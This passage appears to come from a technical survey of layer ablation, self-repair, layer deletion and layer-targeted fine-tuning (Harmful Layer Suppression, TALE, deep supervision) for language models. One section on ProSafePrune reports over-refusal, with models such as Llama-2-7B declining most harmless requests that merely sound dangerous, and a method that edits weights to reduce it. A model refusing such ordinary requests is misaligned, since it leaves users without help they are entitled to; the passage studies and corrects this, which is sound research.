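Ablation can also miss a useful layer because the rest of the model compensates for its absence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,209 factual prompts on a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced one layer's attention output with outputs from other prompts and measured how each later layer's contribution changed.

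The measure was the logit of the model's preferred answer, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. After an ablation, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to this logit. Late MLPs, which often lowered the logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the model, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

For example, suppose a layer adds 1.0 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, and the total lead is 0.5. If later layers did not compensate, removing the layer would leave a lead of −0.5 and change the answer. If they restored 0.7, the lead would be 0.2 and the answer would stay the same, so a test based on accuracy would show no effect.

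The compensation varies widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from models running on ordinary text. They found that later parts of the model sometimes overcorrected, so the model did better without a head that had directly supported the right answer. If this happens often enough on a task, the rule will label a useful part as harmful.

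Rushing and Nanda trace some of the repair, possibly 30%, to the normalisation step before the model computes its logits. This step divides the stream by a number proportional to its length, and removing a part usually makes the stream shorter. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, of which one head supplies 0.3. If removing that head lowers the divisor enough to scale everything up by 5%, the new logit is 1.05 × 9.7, or about 10.2, so the logit rises even though the head was helping.

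This effect matters less for PragWorld's labels, because the final normalisation scales the logits of "yes" and "no" by the same factor and can't change which is larger. Normalisation inside later layers can still affect the answer. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the stream's length most, or holding the normalisation factors at their original values. In the true/false task that Ahmad and colleagues studied, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation.

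Ahmad and colleagues attribute most of what looks like repair to counterweights, parts that already oppose an earlier signal in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes the opposition to it. They tested this in four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, by gradually changing one or two neurons that carried just over half of the signal for the true/false answer. Within the normal range of activity, a later part's contribution followed a straight line:

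contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose applied to the earlier neurons, "own" is the later part's contribution at the midpoint, and γ is the slope. A later part with a negative γ is a counterweight. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between.

This account fits the late MLPs in McGrath and colleagues' experiments better than the attention layers that became more active. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text were removed one at a time, backup heads contributed more, while heads that suppress copied words weakened until almost no suppression remained. Further removals would therefore get less compensation from reduced suppression.

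A layer that contains many counterweights works against the right answer in the intact model, so switching it off may raise accuracy and get it labelled harmful. Suppressing the layer in training could then remove a correction that the model needs on other questions. McGrath and colleagues saw this opposition mostly in late MLPs. This may be related to PragWorld's harmful label for the last layer of Phi-3.5-mini, though nobody has tested the connection.

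Neighbouring layers can oppose each other too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2 but not Phi, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs was about −0.2 (−1 means opposite directions). If both outputs have the same length, the second layer cancels a fifth of the first. The strength of the correction also depends on how much the previous layer added. A layer may therefore count as useful mainly because it corrects the previous one. PragWorld's harmful layers 19 and 20 in Qwen2.5-7B are neighbours, so they are worth testing together as well as separately.

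Joint ablation is the most direct way to find layers that compensate for each other. If removing two layers together reduces performance much more than the sum of their separate effects, single-layer tests have underestimated the importance of at least one of them. Another check is to ablate one layer while holding the outputs of all later layers at their normal values, which isolates the ablated layer's direct contribution. A large direct contribution with a small overall effect indicates that later layers compensate for the removal.

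The overall effect is still the better guide for suppression, since later layers will also respond when training weakens a layer. Overlooking layers is a bigger problem for amplification, because a layer with useful information in its output may never be selected.

### Where to intervene

Even when a layer's label is reliable, that layer may not be the best one to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it is, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could already recall correctly.

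They used causal tracing to locate a fact. They gave the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and added random noise to the vectors for "Paris", which made the right answer much less likely. Then they restored the original MLP outputs, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. The layers that restored the most seemed to carry the fact.

Next they tried to replace each fact with a false one using ROME, a method that edits a weight matrix in a single MLP. They did this at each of nine layers and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

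The tracing results barely helped predict which edits would work. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13).

Tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model had already learned. Across these tests the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. These results address the objection that ROME left little variation for tracing to explain, since it scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. The main conclusion also held when they located facts by zeroing layers' outputs instead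 of restoring them.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one can override what others contribute. Tracing identifies where the information is during normal use, which is not necessarily where a change would work best. They acknowledge that they tested only short factual prompts and two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

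Harmful Layer Suppression matches its intervention to its diagnostic test more closely than fact editing does, because its penalty shrinks the same MLP outputs that the ablation test removes. But training also changes many other weights, and plain fine-tuning may fix the errors through those changes. Applying the same penalty to an equal number of randomly chosen layers at similar depths would show whether the labels contribute to the gain, but Vashistha and colleagues report no such run.

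### Labels that move

Fine-tuning can change a layer's label, as it did in Phi-3.5-mini, so a penalty may stay on a layer that has become useful and hurt task performance. Holding some layers fixed can also shift damage to others (see the section on holding layers in place).

Some relationships between layers are probably more stable. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent correction between neighbouring layers in OLMo 7B when it was 5% of the way through pre-training, but one had appeared by 21% and grew stronger after that. Since this pattern develops over hundreds of billions of tokens, fine-tuning for a few passes through 2,114 examples is unlikely to remove it, though it could change whether a particular correction helps with PragWorld.

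Repeating the full test often would take a lot of compute. For a 32-layer model and 500 questions, the test takes 33 × 500 = 16,500 forward passes. Three epochs on PragWorld's training examples take 6,342 forward passes, each followed by a backward pass that typically needs about twice as much compute. The total is equivalent to roughly 19,000 forward passes. If the conversations are of similar length, one complete relabelling therefore takes nearly as much compute as the training run.

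To use less compute, researchers could run the full test on the original model and again after plain fine-tuning, to find the layers that stay harmful. During regularised training, they could recheck only the penalised layers after each pass through the data. Rechecking five layers takes 3,000 forward passes, including the run with no layers switched off. A new task or a different mix of alterations requires a new full test, because the layers that interfere may differ.

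## Suppressing harmful layers during fine-tuning

Harmful Layer Suppression (HLS) keeps the harmful layers in the model but penalises the size of their MLP outputs during fine-tuning. The effect depends on how large the penalty is compared with the task loss, and on which weights training can change to reduce the penalty. Some related methods delete whole layers, while others suppress only a few neurons or directions within a layer.

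### The suppression loss

Vashistha and colleagues use a single loss for both of their methods:

total loss = cross-entropy + α × amplification loss + β × suppression loss

The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1, and for HLS on its own α is zero. The suppression loss is

L_suppress = (1/|H|) Σ_l (1/N) Σ_i ‖h_(l,i)‖²

where H is the set of harmful layers, |H| is the number of layers in it, N is the number of examples, and h_(l,i) is the MLP output of layer l on example i. The expression ‖h‖² is the squared length of the vector, which is the sum of its squared entries. For the output (−0.1, 0.4) it is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. If a second harmful layer outputs (0.3, 0.1), with a squared length of 0.10, the suppression loss for that example is the average of the two, 0.135.

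The loss is an average over layers, so each layer added to the list weakens the penalty on the others. Because the loss squares the norm of each layer's output, layers with large outputs can dominate it. If one of five harmful layers has outputs with five times the norm of the other four, it accounts for 25/29 of the loss, or 86%.

### What the penalty does to a layer's output

For a single output h, the gradient of the penalty is 2βh/|H|. If training could adjust h directly, a step of size η would give

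h_new = (1 − 2ηβ/|H|) × h

The penalty shrinks every entry in a layer's output by the same percentage. Suppose that in the output (−0.1, 0.4) the first entry favours the wrong answer and the second favours the right one. Halving the vector gives (−0.05, 0.2), which removes half of the misleading signal and half of the useful one. The penalty doesn't depend on the right answer, so it can't distinguish the two signals.

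The cross-entropy term can. In a simplified case, the task loss rises with the square of an entry's distance from its best value x*. Let k measure how steeply it rises, and let s = 2β/|H| be the corresponding figure for the penalty. The total loss is then lowest at

x = x* × k/(k + s)

An entry with k nine times as large as s keeps 90% of its value, and one with k equal to s keeps half. Given enough training, HLS shrinks an entry to zero if it makes no difference to the training questions (k = 0). PragWorld's examples are all yes/no questions about short conversations, so the penalty could remove entries the layer uses for other kinds of text (see "Checking for damage to other abilities").

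This gradual shrinking also differs from the ablation test that produced the labels. The test removed the whole output at once without retraining the model, whereas in HLS the later layers train as the output shrinks. A layer that does harm at full strength and none at zero could still do harm at half strength, possibly more than at full strength. Multiplying the MLP's output by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 before training, to see whether accuracy rises steadily, is a check that takes little compute.

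### Which weights can respond

Training can change h only by changing weights, and LoRA changes those only through low-rank additions. In their general fine-tuning set-up, Vashistha and colleagues applied these additions to the attention and MLP matrices, the token embeddings and the final matrix that produces the output scores, with a learning rate of 0.0001. The HLS runs probably used the same set-up, but they don't restate it for those runs.

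The MLPs in these models have three matrices:

h = W_down × [σ(W_gate x) · (W_up x)]

Here x is the MLP's normalised input, the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ is a function that is close to zero for very negative numbers.

A rank-8 addition to W_down can change the output in only eight directions. Vectors in Phi-3.5-mini have 3,072 entries, so the addition can't shrink the whole output in proportion, as the gradient would require. The penalty falls fastest if the addition reduces the output along the eight directions where it is largest, but those aren't necessarily the misleading ones. Changing W_gate can have a broader effect, because a low-rank change that pushes many gate values far below zero would turn down most of the MLP at once.

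Training can also reduce a harmful layer's output by changing the layer's input. The penalty's gradient reaches the attention part of the same layer, every earlier layer and the token embeddings. Normalisation removes the input's scale, so earlier layers can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking the residual stream. They have to change its direction, which affects every other layer that uses it.

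In Phi-3.5-mini the last layer is on the penalised list, so the penalty's gradient reaches all 32 layers. In Qwen2.5-7B the highest penalised layer is 20, so layers 21 to 27 are trained only on the task loss. Blocking the penalty's gradient at the input of each penalised MLP would limit its effect to that MLP's three matrices, but Vashistha and colleagues report no such variant.

### How strong the penalty is

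The strength of HLS depends on a detail that the paper leaves unclear. Vashistha and colleagues describe the suppression loss both as the mean squared activation and as the mean squared norm. The first divides the sum of squares by the number of entries in the vector and the second doesn't. For a vector of 3,072 entries with a typical size of 0.5, the difference is large:

| Reading | Suppression loss | Added to the total at β = 0.001 |
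|---|---|---|
| Mean squared activation | 0.25 | 0.00025 |
| Squared norm | 768 | 0.77 |

The HLS formula shows the squared norm, but the accompanying text describes the mean squared activation. With the mean, the penalty reduction of 0.00025 would offset the rise in cross-entropy when the probability of the right answer falls from 0.90 to 0.8998. With the squared norm, the reduction of 0.77 would offset a fall from 0.90 to 0.42. HLS is therefore close to plain fine-tuning if the penalty uses the mean, but the penalty can outweigh the task if it uses the squared norm.

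The text also refers to an average over all tokens, whereas the formula has one vector per example. If the penalty covers only the last token, it doesn't constrain what the layer does in the rest of the conversation.

It is also unclear which vector the penalty applies to. The project page by Vashistha and colleagues describes a penalty on the MLP output, but the paper adds in brackets that this is the residual vector just after the MLP. In the example from the first section, the residual stream was (1.5, 0.2) before the MLP added (−0.1, 0.4). A penalty on the MLP output is smallest when the MLP adds nothing, whereas a penalty on the stream is smallest when the MLP adds (−1.5, −0.2) and cancels everything the earlier layers added. That output is more than three times as long as the original, so the penalty would strengthen the layer it was meant to suppress.

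Massive activations would make a penalty on the residual stream worse. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, most entries of the stream are around 0.5, and one entry of the first token is 1,000. That entry contributes 1,000,000 to the sum of squares, while all the others together contribute about 154,000. The penalty would therefore mostly act on that one entry, which attention in later layers depends on.

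Readers can check these points in the released code. A new implementation could divide each layer's squared output by its value in the unmodified model. The loss would then start at 1 for every layer and every model, so layers with larger outputs would not dominate at the start, and β = 0.1 would initially add 0.1 to the total.

The reported settings are as follows, with layers counted from 0.

| | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
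|---|---|---|
| Layers penalised | 7, 11, 13, 17, 31 | 5, 15, 19, 20 |
| β | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Vashistha and colleagues don't explain why they left out Phi's layers 5 and 6, which they had also labelled harmful. They also report results for only one value of β (see "Comparing suppression with amplification"), so we can't tell whether a stronger or weaker penalty would have worked better.

### Deleting layers outright

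A very strong penalty would drive an MLP's output to zero. *TELL-TALE* goes one step further and deletes whole layers, including the attention part, so that the stream passes through unchanged. Its algorithm, TALE (Task-Aware Layer Elimination), involves no training:

1. Leave out each remaining layer in turn and measure accuracy on a set of validation questions for the task.
2. Permanently delete the layer whose removal gives the highest accuracy.
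3. Repeat with the shortened model until accuracy falls below a threshold.

The experiments set the threshold at 8% below the original accuracy so that the search could continue through small losses in case later deletions made up for them. Accuracy never recovered once it had dropped below the starting level. The search yields two useful models, the most accurate one it found and the one with the fewest layers that roughly matches the original's accuracy.

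Every round retests all the remaining layers in the shortened model, so the choice accounts for layers that compensate for each other. HLS penalises four or five layers together, but bases this on tests that switched off each one alone. Repeating the ablation test in this greedy way, with MLPs instead of whole layers, would be an easy improvement.

The criterion for choosing layers matters too. When the team used TALE to delete the layers that least changed the stream's direction, instead of choosing them by accuracy, deleting two layers lowered Llama's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 79.5% to 58.5%. They also estimated how much information about the answer the stream held after each layer. The model performed very poorly when they deleted every layer where this information dropped, so a layer that seems to lose information can still be necessary.

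TALE needed about 500 validation questions to choose which layers to delete consistently. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, it deleted layers 19, 20, 22, 29 and 32 (counting from 1) with 200 questions, but with 500 it deleted layer 21 instead of layer 22. For Qwen2.5-7B, it chose different layers with 100 questions than with 500 on two of the three tasks. Increasing the number of questions from 500 to 1,000 didn't change the chosen layers for either model. The search took one to three hours per task on a single A100 graphics card.

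Some of the gains are large. On GSM8K-Hard, a set of longer maths word problems, deleting one layer raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 39.0% to 59.0%. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, deleting eight layers raised the score of Lucie 7B, a French-English model, from 13% to 54%. But guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so a model at 13% must often fail to give a valid answer. Much of Lucie's gain may come from answering in the required format.

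The same may be true of the maths result. With eight solved examples in the prompt, Llama scored 60.67% on GSM8K-Hard without any deletion, and TALE found no layer worth removing. Deleting a layer and showing examples each brought the model to about the same level, so they may fix the same problem. Answers were also limited to 200 tokens, which would disadvantage a model that reasons at length.

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the given options avoids the problem of format. Under this scoring method, layer deletion raised Llama's accuracy by 3.0 to 5.2 points on four reading and common-sense tasks. These smaller gains are better evidence that some layers interfere with a task.

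Liu and colleagues suspected that interference arises because pre-training has to fit many kinds of text at once, but this can't be the only cause. The *TELL-TALE* team trained a small transformer from scratch on a single task, predicting the values of linear functions, and still found layers that made its predictions worse.

### Deletion combined with fine-tuning

*TELL-TALE* tested whether suppressing layers still helps once the model has been fine-tuned, which is the important question for layer regularisation. The fine-tuning used LoRA at rank 64 over ten epochs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, and in CommonsenseQA it answers multiple-choice everyday questions.

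| | Winogrande | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 53.83 | 54.87 | 72.20 |
| Layers deleted | 56.67 | 59.90 | 75.30 |
| Fine-tuned | 85.00 | 63.62 | 81.88 |
| Deleted, then fine-tuned | 87.06 | 63.49 | 81.80 |
| Fine-tuned, then deleted | 86.74 | 64.21 | 83.40 |
| Deleted, fine-tuned, deleted again | 87.37 | 64.01 | 82.90 |

Deletion alone gained five points on MMLU, but after fine-tuning the shortened model was no better than the full one. The three-point gain on CommonsenseQA also disappeared after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone apparently corrected the interference, which agrees with the finding that plain fine-tuning weakened the harmful layers in Phi-3.5-mini. So a gain from switching off a layer in the unmodified model is a poor predictor of how much HLS will add.

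Winogrande was the only benchmark where deleting layers first still helped after fine-tuning. The scores are consistent with a test set of 1,267 questions, so the improvement from 85.00% to 87.06% is 26 more correct answers. Two separately trained models could easily disagree on 150 questions, in which case a net difference of 26 would be about two standard deviations. Training both versions with several random seeds would show whether the improvement is real.

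The same experiment showed a larger gain on GSM8K, the full set of maths problems, where deleting a layer before fine-tuning raised the fine-tuned score from 42.70% to 53.96%. This result is harder to interpret because the unmodified model scored only 15.07%, far below the 39.0% that Llama-3.1-8B reached on the harder subset in the other tests. The set-up may have been different, or the result may belong to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the other, smaller model in the experiment. Deleting layers before fine-tuning did not help Qwen2.5-0.5B on its other two tasks, as its Winogrande score stayed at 50.43% and its MMLU score fell from 44.87% to 43.76%.

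Deleting layers after fine-tuning improved Llama slightly on all three of its tasks, by 0.6 to 1.7 points. Some layers may therefore still interfere in a fine-tuned model, and HLS should target these layers.

Deleting a layer is better than damping it when the model will do one known task and speed matters. Each deleted layer saves about 3% of the computation, and shortening Llama before fine-tuning cut the training time on Winogrande by 18.5%. But deletion also removes what the layer contributed to other tasks. Deleting Llama's layer 3 helped with maths, for instance, but deleting early layers brought accuracy on commonsense questions close to zero. HLS leaves the layer in place, so the task loss can preserve the parts that are useful for the task.

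### Removing a few directions

HLS and TALE both treat a layer's output as a unit. If a layer carries both useful and misleading information, a narrower method can remove the misleading information and keep the rest, provided there are examples that distinguish the two.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProSafePrune*, developed such a method for over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests because they look dangerous. An example is "how to kill the lights in the room". They collected three sets of instructions: dangerous ones, ordinary safe ones, and harmless ones that sound dangerous. For each weight matrix in a chosen layer, they then did the following:

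1. Record the matrix's outputs on each set and average them over the tokens of each instruction.
2. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of a set of vectors, to get a few main directions for each set.
3. Build an operator Ω that picks out what the dangerous-sounding set shares with the dangerous set but not with the safe set.
4. Replace the matrix W with (I − λΩ)W, where I leaves a vector unchanged and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove.

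The operator is Ω = (I − P_safe) × P_dangerous × P_sounding, where each P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in that set's main directions. Suppose a dangerous-sounding request produces the output (0.8, 0.5, 0.3). All three entries lie in the dangerous-sounding set's main directions, the first two also lie in the dangerous set's, and the last two also lie in the safe set's. Ω therefore keeps only the first entry. With λ = 0.5, the output becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), whereas a penalty that halved the whole vector would give (0.4, 0.25, 0.15).

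To choose the layers, Chen and colleagues measured how clearly each layer's outputs separated the three sets, and found that the middle layers did this best. They then used 50 instructions to search 5 to 10 layers around the one that separated the sets most clearly, looking for the best balance between answering harmless requests and refusing dangerous ones.

The share of harmless requests that Llama-2-7B answered rose from 11.0% to 73.0% on OR-Bench and from 61.5% to 94.5% on PHTest. The share of dangerous requests it refused fell slightly, from 100% to 98.5% on one test and from 96% to 94% on another. PHTest is the more independent evidence, because the dangerous-sounding instructions in Ω came from OR-Bench. Llama-3-8B refused fewer harmless requests to begin with and improved less on PHTest, from 89.5% to 95.5%.

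The results depended heavily on which directions the operator removed. Without P_sounding, it removed everything specific to dangerous requests. Llama-2-7B then answered 90.5% of the OR-Bench requests but refused only 79.5% and 71.0% of the dangerous requests on the two safety tests. Like a uniform penalty on a layer, this version removed a useful signal along with the unwanted one.

A further test casts doubt on penalising only MLP outputs, as HLS does. Editing only the MLP matrices raised the OR-Bench score from 11.0% to 19.0%. Editing only the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes between tokens, raised it to 30.5%. Editing all the matrices in the chosen layers raised it to 73.0%, almost twice the combined gain from editing each kind separately. If the errors on PragWorld also involve both attention and the MLP, penalising the MLP alone may miss most of the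 problem.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the edit removes only a small share of a matrix. If Ω has rank r, the edit removes at most a fraction r divided by the matrix's stable rank of the sum of squared weights. Stable rank measures how many directions contribute substantially to the matrix. With r = 4 and a stable rank of 200, the limit is 2%. But a small change in the weights can still have a large effect on behaviour, as the three critical weights in Llama-3-8B showed. Scores on general tasks, which mostly stayed level or rose slightly, are better evidence that the edit is mild.

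This approach is preferable to damping a whole layer when researchers can describe the fault clearly and collect examples with and without it. It needs no training and adds no computation when the model runs. It is less suitable for PragWorld's errors so far, because nobody has identified which conversations contain the misleading signal. Researchers could start by comparing questions where a model wrongly answers "no" with those where "no" is correct and the model says so.

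### Correcting a bias from one layer

Another option is to use the ablation results to choose which weights to train, and to penalise the error directly. *Debiasing the Fine-Grained Classification Task in LLMs with Bias-Aware PEFT* (Zhao, Yang and Chen, 2025) did this for tasks with many similar labels, such as naming the emotions in a tweet. Models gave common words like "anger" and "joy" higher scores than rarer ones like "pessimism", regardless of the text. For some rare labels, the score was nearly the same whether or not the label applied. Both problems began in the middle layers and grew with depth.

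To find the layer to train, Zhao and colleagues ran each text through the model twice, once followed by the right label and once by the wrong label that the model scored highest. They copied one layer's attention output from the second run into the first and measured how much the model's final predictions changed. They chose the layer that caused the largest change. In Gemma2-2B, this was layer 15 for one emotion dataset and layer 6 for a hate speech dataset, so the search has to be repeated for each task.

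They then trained only two matrices in that layer, the ones that produce the attention and MLP outputs, plus a small adjustment to the layer's input. Together these made up less than 1% of the model's weights. They also added two terms to the usual loss. The first pulls the average scores of the different labels together, so that no label has a built-in advantage. The second widens the gap between each label's average score when the label applies and its average score when it doesn't.

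This is almost the reverse of HLS, which penalises the chosen layers but lets weights throughout the model change to reduce the penalty. Here the extra terms measure bias in the final scores, and only the chosen layer can change to correct it. The method is therefore a natural candidate for PragWorld, where part of the problem is a bias towards answering "no".

The table gives Gemma2-2B's F1 scores, which combine the share of a label's cases that the model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. CRISPR is an earlier method that needs no training. It removes the neurons that contribute most to biased labels.

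| | TweetEmotion | GoEmotions | SST-5 | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 59.33 | 27.96 | 38.38 | 53.87 |
| CRISPR | 61.13 | 30.43 | 35.44 | 56.52 |
| LoRA | 73.95 | 50.11 | 54.83 | 15.83 |
| One layer with both extra terms | 75.87 | 56.17 | 55.70 | 65.67 |

Removing neurons with CRISPR helped only a little. Across five models and five datasets, it raised the score in 19 of 25 cases, and the average gain over all 25 was 2.2 points. It is worth trying when there is too little data for fine-tuning, but it is a weak substitute when there is enough.

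Training one layer did slightly better than LoRA on TweetEmotion and SST-5 and clearly better on GoEmotions. The huge difference on TweetHate is weaker evidence, because LoRA and full fine-tuning both scored between 13 and 16 points with every model, which looks like a failure of the baselines on very unbalanced data. With Mistral-7B, the one-layer method lowered the TweetHate score from 63.06 to 55.67. The one-layer method also disturbed the models' prediction of ordinary text less than LoRA did. But LoRA didn't have the two extra loss terms, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of choosing a layer from the benefit of a better loss.

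On GoEmotions, Gemma2-2B scored 56.17 with both terms of the loss and 49.94 with neither. It scored 54.60 with only the term that separates cases where a label applies from cases where it doesn't. With only the term that evens out the labels, it scored 37.84, worse than with neither. Suppressing the model's preference for certain labels helped only when training also strengthened the signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

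## Amplifying useful layers during fine-tuning

Useful Layer Amplification (ULA) trains the model so that a small classifier can read the right answer from a useful layer's output. Despite its name, it doesn't make that output larger. Image researchers used the same idea in 2014, and recent language models use similar losses. Other methods favour certain layers more literally, such as by scaling them up, running them twice or training only those layers.

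### The amplification loss

Vashistha and colleagues attach a classifier f_l to each useful layer l. It takes the layer's MLP output h_(l,i) on example i, passes it through two small layers of its own, and produces one score for "yes" and one for "no". The amplification loss is the average cross-entropy of these classifiers:

L_amplify = (1/|U|) Σ_l (1/N) Σ_i CE(f_l(h_(l,i)), y_i)

Here U is the set of useful layers and y_i is the right answer. For ULA on its own, the weight β of the suppression loss is zero. Suppose the classifiers on two layers give the right answer probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. Their losses are 0.51 and 0.22, so the amplification loss for that example is 0.37.

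Each classifier presumably reads the vector at the last token. The question comes after the conversation, so the vectors of earlier tokens can't contain its answer. The model still answers through its normal output, so it doesn't need the classifiers after training.

As with the HLS penalty, the gradient reaches the chosen layer and everything before it, but no later layer.

| | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
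|---|---|---|
| Layers with a classifier | 2, 9 | 0, 3, 13 |
| α | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Layers the extra gradient reaches | 0–9 | 0–13 |
| Layers trained only on the task loss | 10–31 | 14–27 |

The team also labelled Phi's layer 16 useful but gave it no classifier. Adding one would have extended the gradient to seven more layers.

### Readable, not larger

The simplest case is a classifier with a single layer of weights. Let w be the direction in which the score of the right answer rises fastest relative to the wrong one, and let p be the classifier's probability for the right answer. If training could adjust h directly, a step of size η would give

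h_new = h + η × (α/|U|) × (1 − p) × w

The push is only along w and fades as the classifier becomes confident. In a two-layer classifier, w varies from example to example, but the same principle applies.

Suppose w is (0, 2) and the MLP outputs (2.0, 0.1) for a question. The classifier then assigns the right answer a probability of 0.55. Doubling the output to (4.0, 0.2) raises this only to 0.60, while changing it to (0.5, 1.0) raises it to 0.88, even though that vector is only a little over half as long as the original. The loss falls when "yes" and "no" questions are clearly separated, and making the output larger is a poor way to separate them.

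The classifier's input is the MLP's output, not the residual stream, so it doesn't receive what earlier layers have already added. If the stream contains the answer when it enters layer 9, the MLP there has to write the answer again for the classifier to detect it.

### What α = 0.001 can do

An untrained classifier gives each answer a probability of about 0.5, so its loss is 0.69. At α = 0.001, that loss adds about 0.0007 to the total loss. Reducing the classifier's loss to zero would offset a drop in the model's own probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.8994.

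Comparing gradients gives a similar result. When a model gives the right answer a probability of p, cross-entropy pushes that answer's score up with a strength of 1 − p. At p = 0.9, the task loss pushes with a strength of 0.1. Each of Phi's two untrained classifiers pushes with a strength of 0.5 × 0.001/2 = 0.00025, which is 400 times weaker. The two would be equal only if the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.99975. The gap is large, although the comparison is rough because gradients change in size as they pass down through the network.

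ULA at this setting could still matter late in training, when the model is almost certain of the training answers. It could also matter if the task gradients from different examples cancel out in some direction while the gradients from the classifiers add up. Three passes through the training data leave limited time for either to happen.

The classifiers may learn much faster than the model changes. Only the amplification loss trains them, and Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, which largely cancels the factor of 0.001. The factor still weakens the loss's effect on the model's own weights, because the task gradient dominates there. The classifiers could therefore become accurate while the layers under them end up nearly the same as after plain fine-tuning.

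A much larger α has its own risk. *Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds extra output heads that predict tokens further ahead. The models tended to lower the extra losses at the expense of the main one, because the extra losses were higher. The method therefore uses one factor to set the weight of the extra losses and another to change it during training. Vashistha and colleagues report only α = 0.001 for ULA, so the obvious experiment is to train with α at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, using the same random seeds each time.

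### Deep supervision

Deep supervision means training hidden layers to predict the answer. *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2014) attached a classifier to every hidden layer of an image network and trained them all together with the final output. On the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 0.50% to 0.39% with one type of classifier (11 fewer mistakes) and from 0.56% to 0.51% with another (5 fewer).

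Lee and colleagues were concerned that good features for a hidden classifier might not be the best ones for the final prediction. They therefore made each extra term switch itself off:

extra term for layer m = α_m × max(0, classifier loss − γ)

Once the classifier's loss falls to the threshold γ, the term is zero and the layer is free to serve the final output. In another version, the weight α_m decays during training. ULA has neither safeguard, though at α = 0.001 it may not need one.

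Part of the original motivation for the method has since weakened. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a talk looking back on the method, lists vanishing gradients among the problems of training deep networks in 2013. These gradients become so small on their way down that early layers barely learn. In a transformer, the residual stream gives every layer a direct path to the output, so early layers get a usable gradient from the task loss alone.

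Deep supervision can also lower accuracy. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) notes this risk for very deep image networks with simple classifiers on their hidden layers. An early layer that has to separate the classes may discard details that later layers need.

### Intermediate losses in recent language models

The clearest recent results come from reinforcement learning, where a model generates several answers to a question and training makes the better ones more likely. In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this to an intermediate layer before training the whole model. They multiplied the residual stream after that layer by the unembedding matrix, which normally converts the final vector into token scores, to get a next-token prediction from partway through the model. They trained this prediction for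 30 steps, then switched to the usual objective.

The table gives the average score on four sets of competition-style maths problems. OctoThinker-8B is a version of Llama with extra training on reasoning.

| Layer trained first | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.08 | 64.23 | 24.11 |
| Layer 6 | 58.51 | 66.36 | 4.27 |
| A middle layer (26, 21 and 16) | 57.98 | 53.56 | 4.03 |
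| A late layer (35, 35 and 30) | 58.34 | 60.66 | 27.79 |

Choosing the best layer added two to four points. In Qwen3-4B, all three layers tried helped, but in OctoThinker-8B, two of them left the model close to its untrained score of 3.75. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing the last layer whose MLP makes the prediction less certain. This rule picked the best of the three layers in each of these models and in a fourth, smaller one. That is promising, but four models is a small sample.

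The length of this first phase mattered even more. With 50 steps instead of 30, Qwen3-4B's average fell to 42.11, below its untrained score of 47.44, and with 70 steps it fell to 9.89. Layer 6 at first became more similar to the final layers, as intended, but further training made the whole model worse at predicting text. This phase doesn't reward the final output, whereas ULA keeps the task loss throughout, so ULA is much less likely to collapse in this way. Still, the results show that a model can perform badly even when an intermediate layer is readable.

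Another approach is to train intermediate states to encode intermediate results. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) trains models on chains of steps that they have to work out internally. An extra linear head predicts the result of each step from the last layer's vectors, at one token position per step, and its loss has the same weight as the loss on the answer. The rationale is that a model trained only on the final answer has to discover all the steps by itself.

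This suggests that intermediate facts would be a better target for ULA's early classifiers than final answers. An early layer may be able to represent that Noah's oranges are not in the garage before it can represent the answer to a question that depends on this fact. Researchers could generate labels for these facts automatically from PragWorld's GRICE-style conversations.

### Four objections and how to test them

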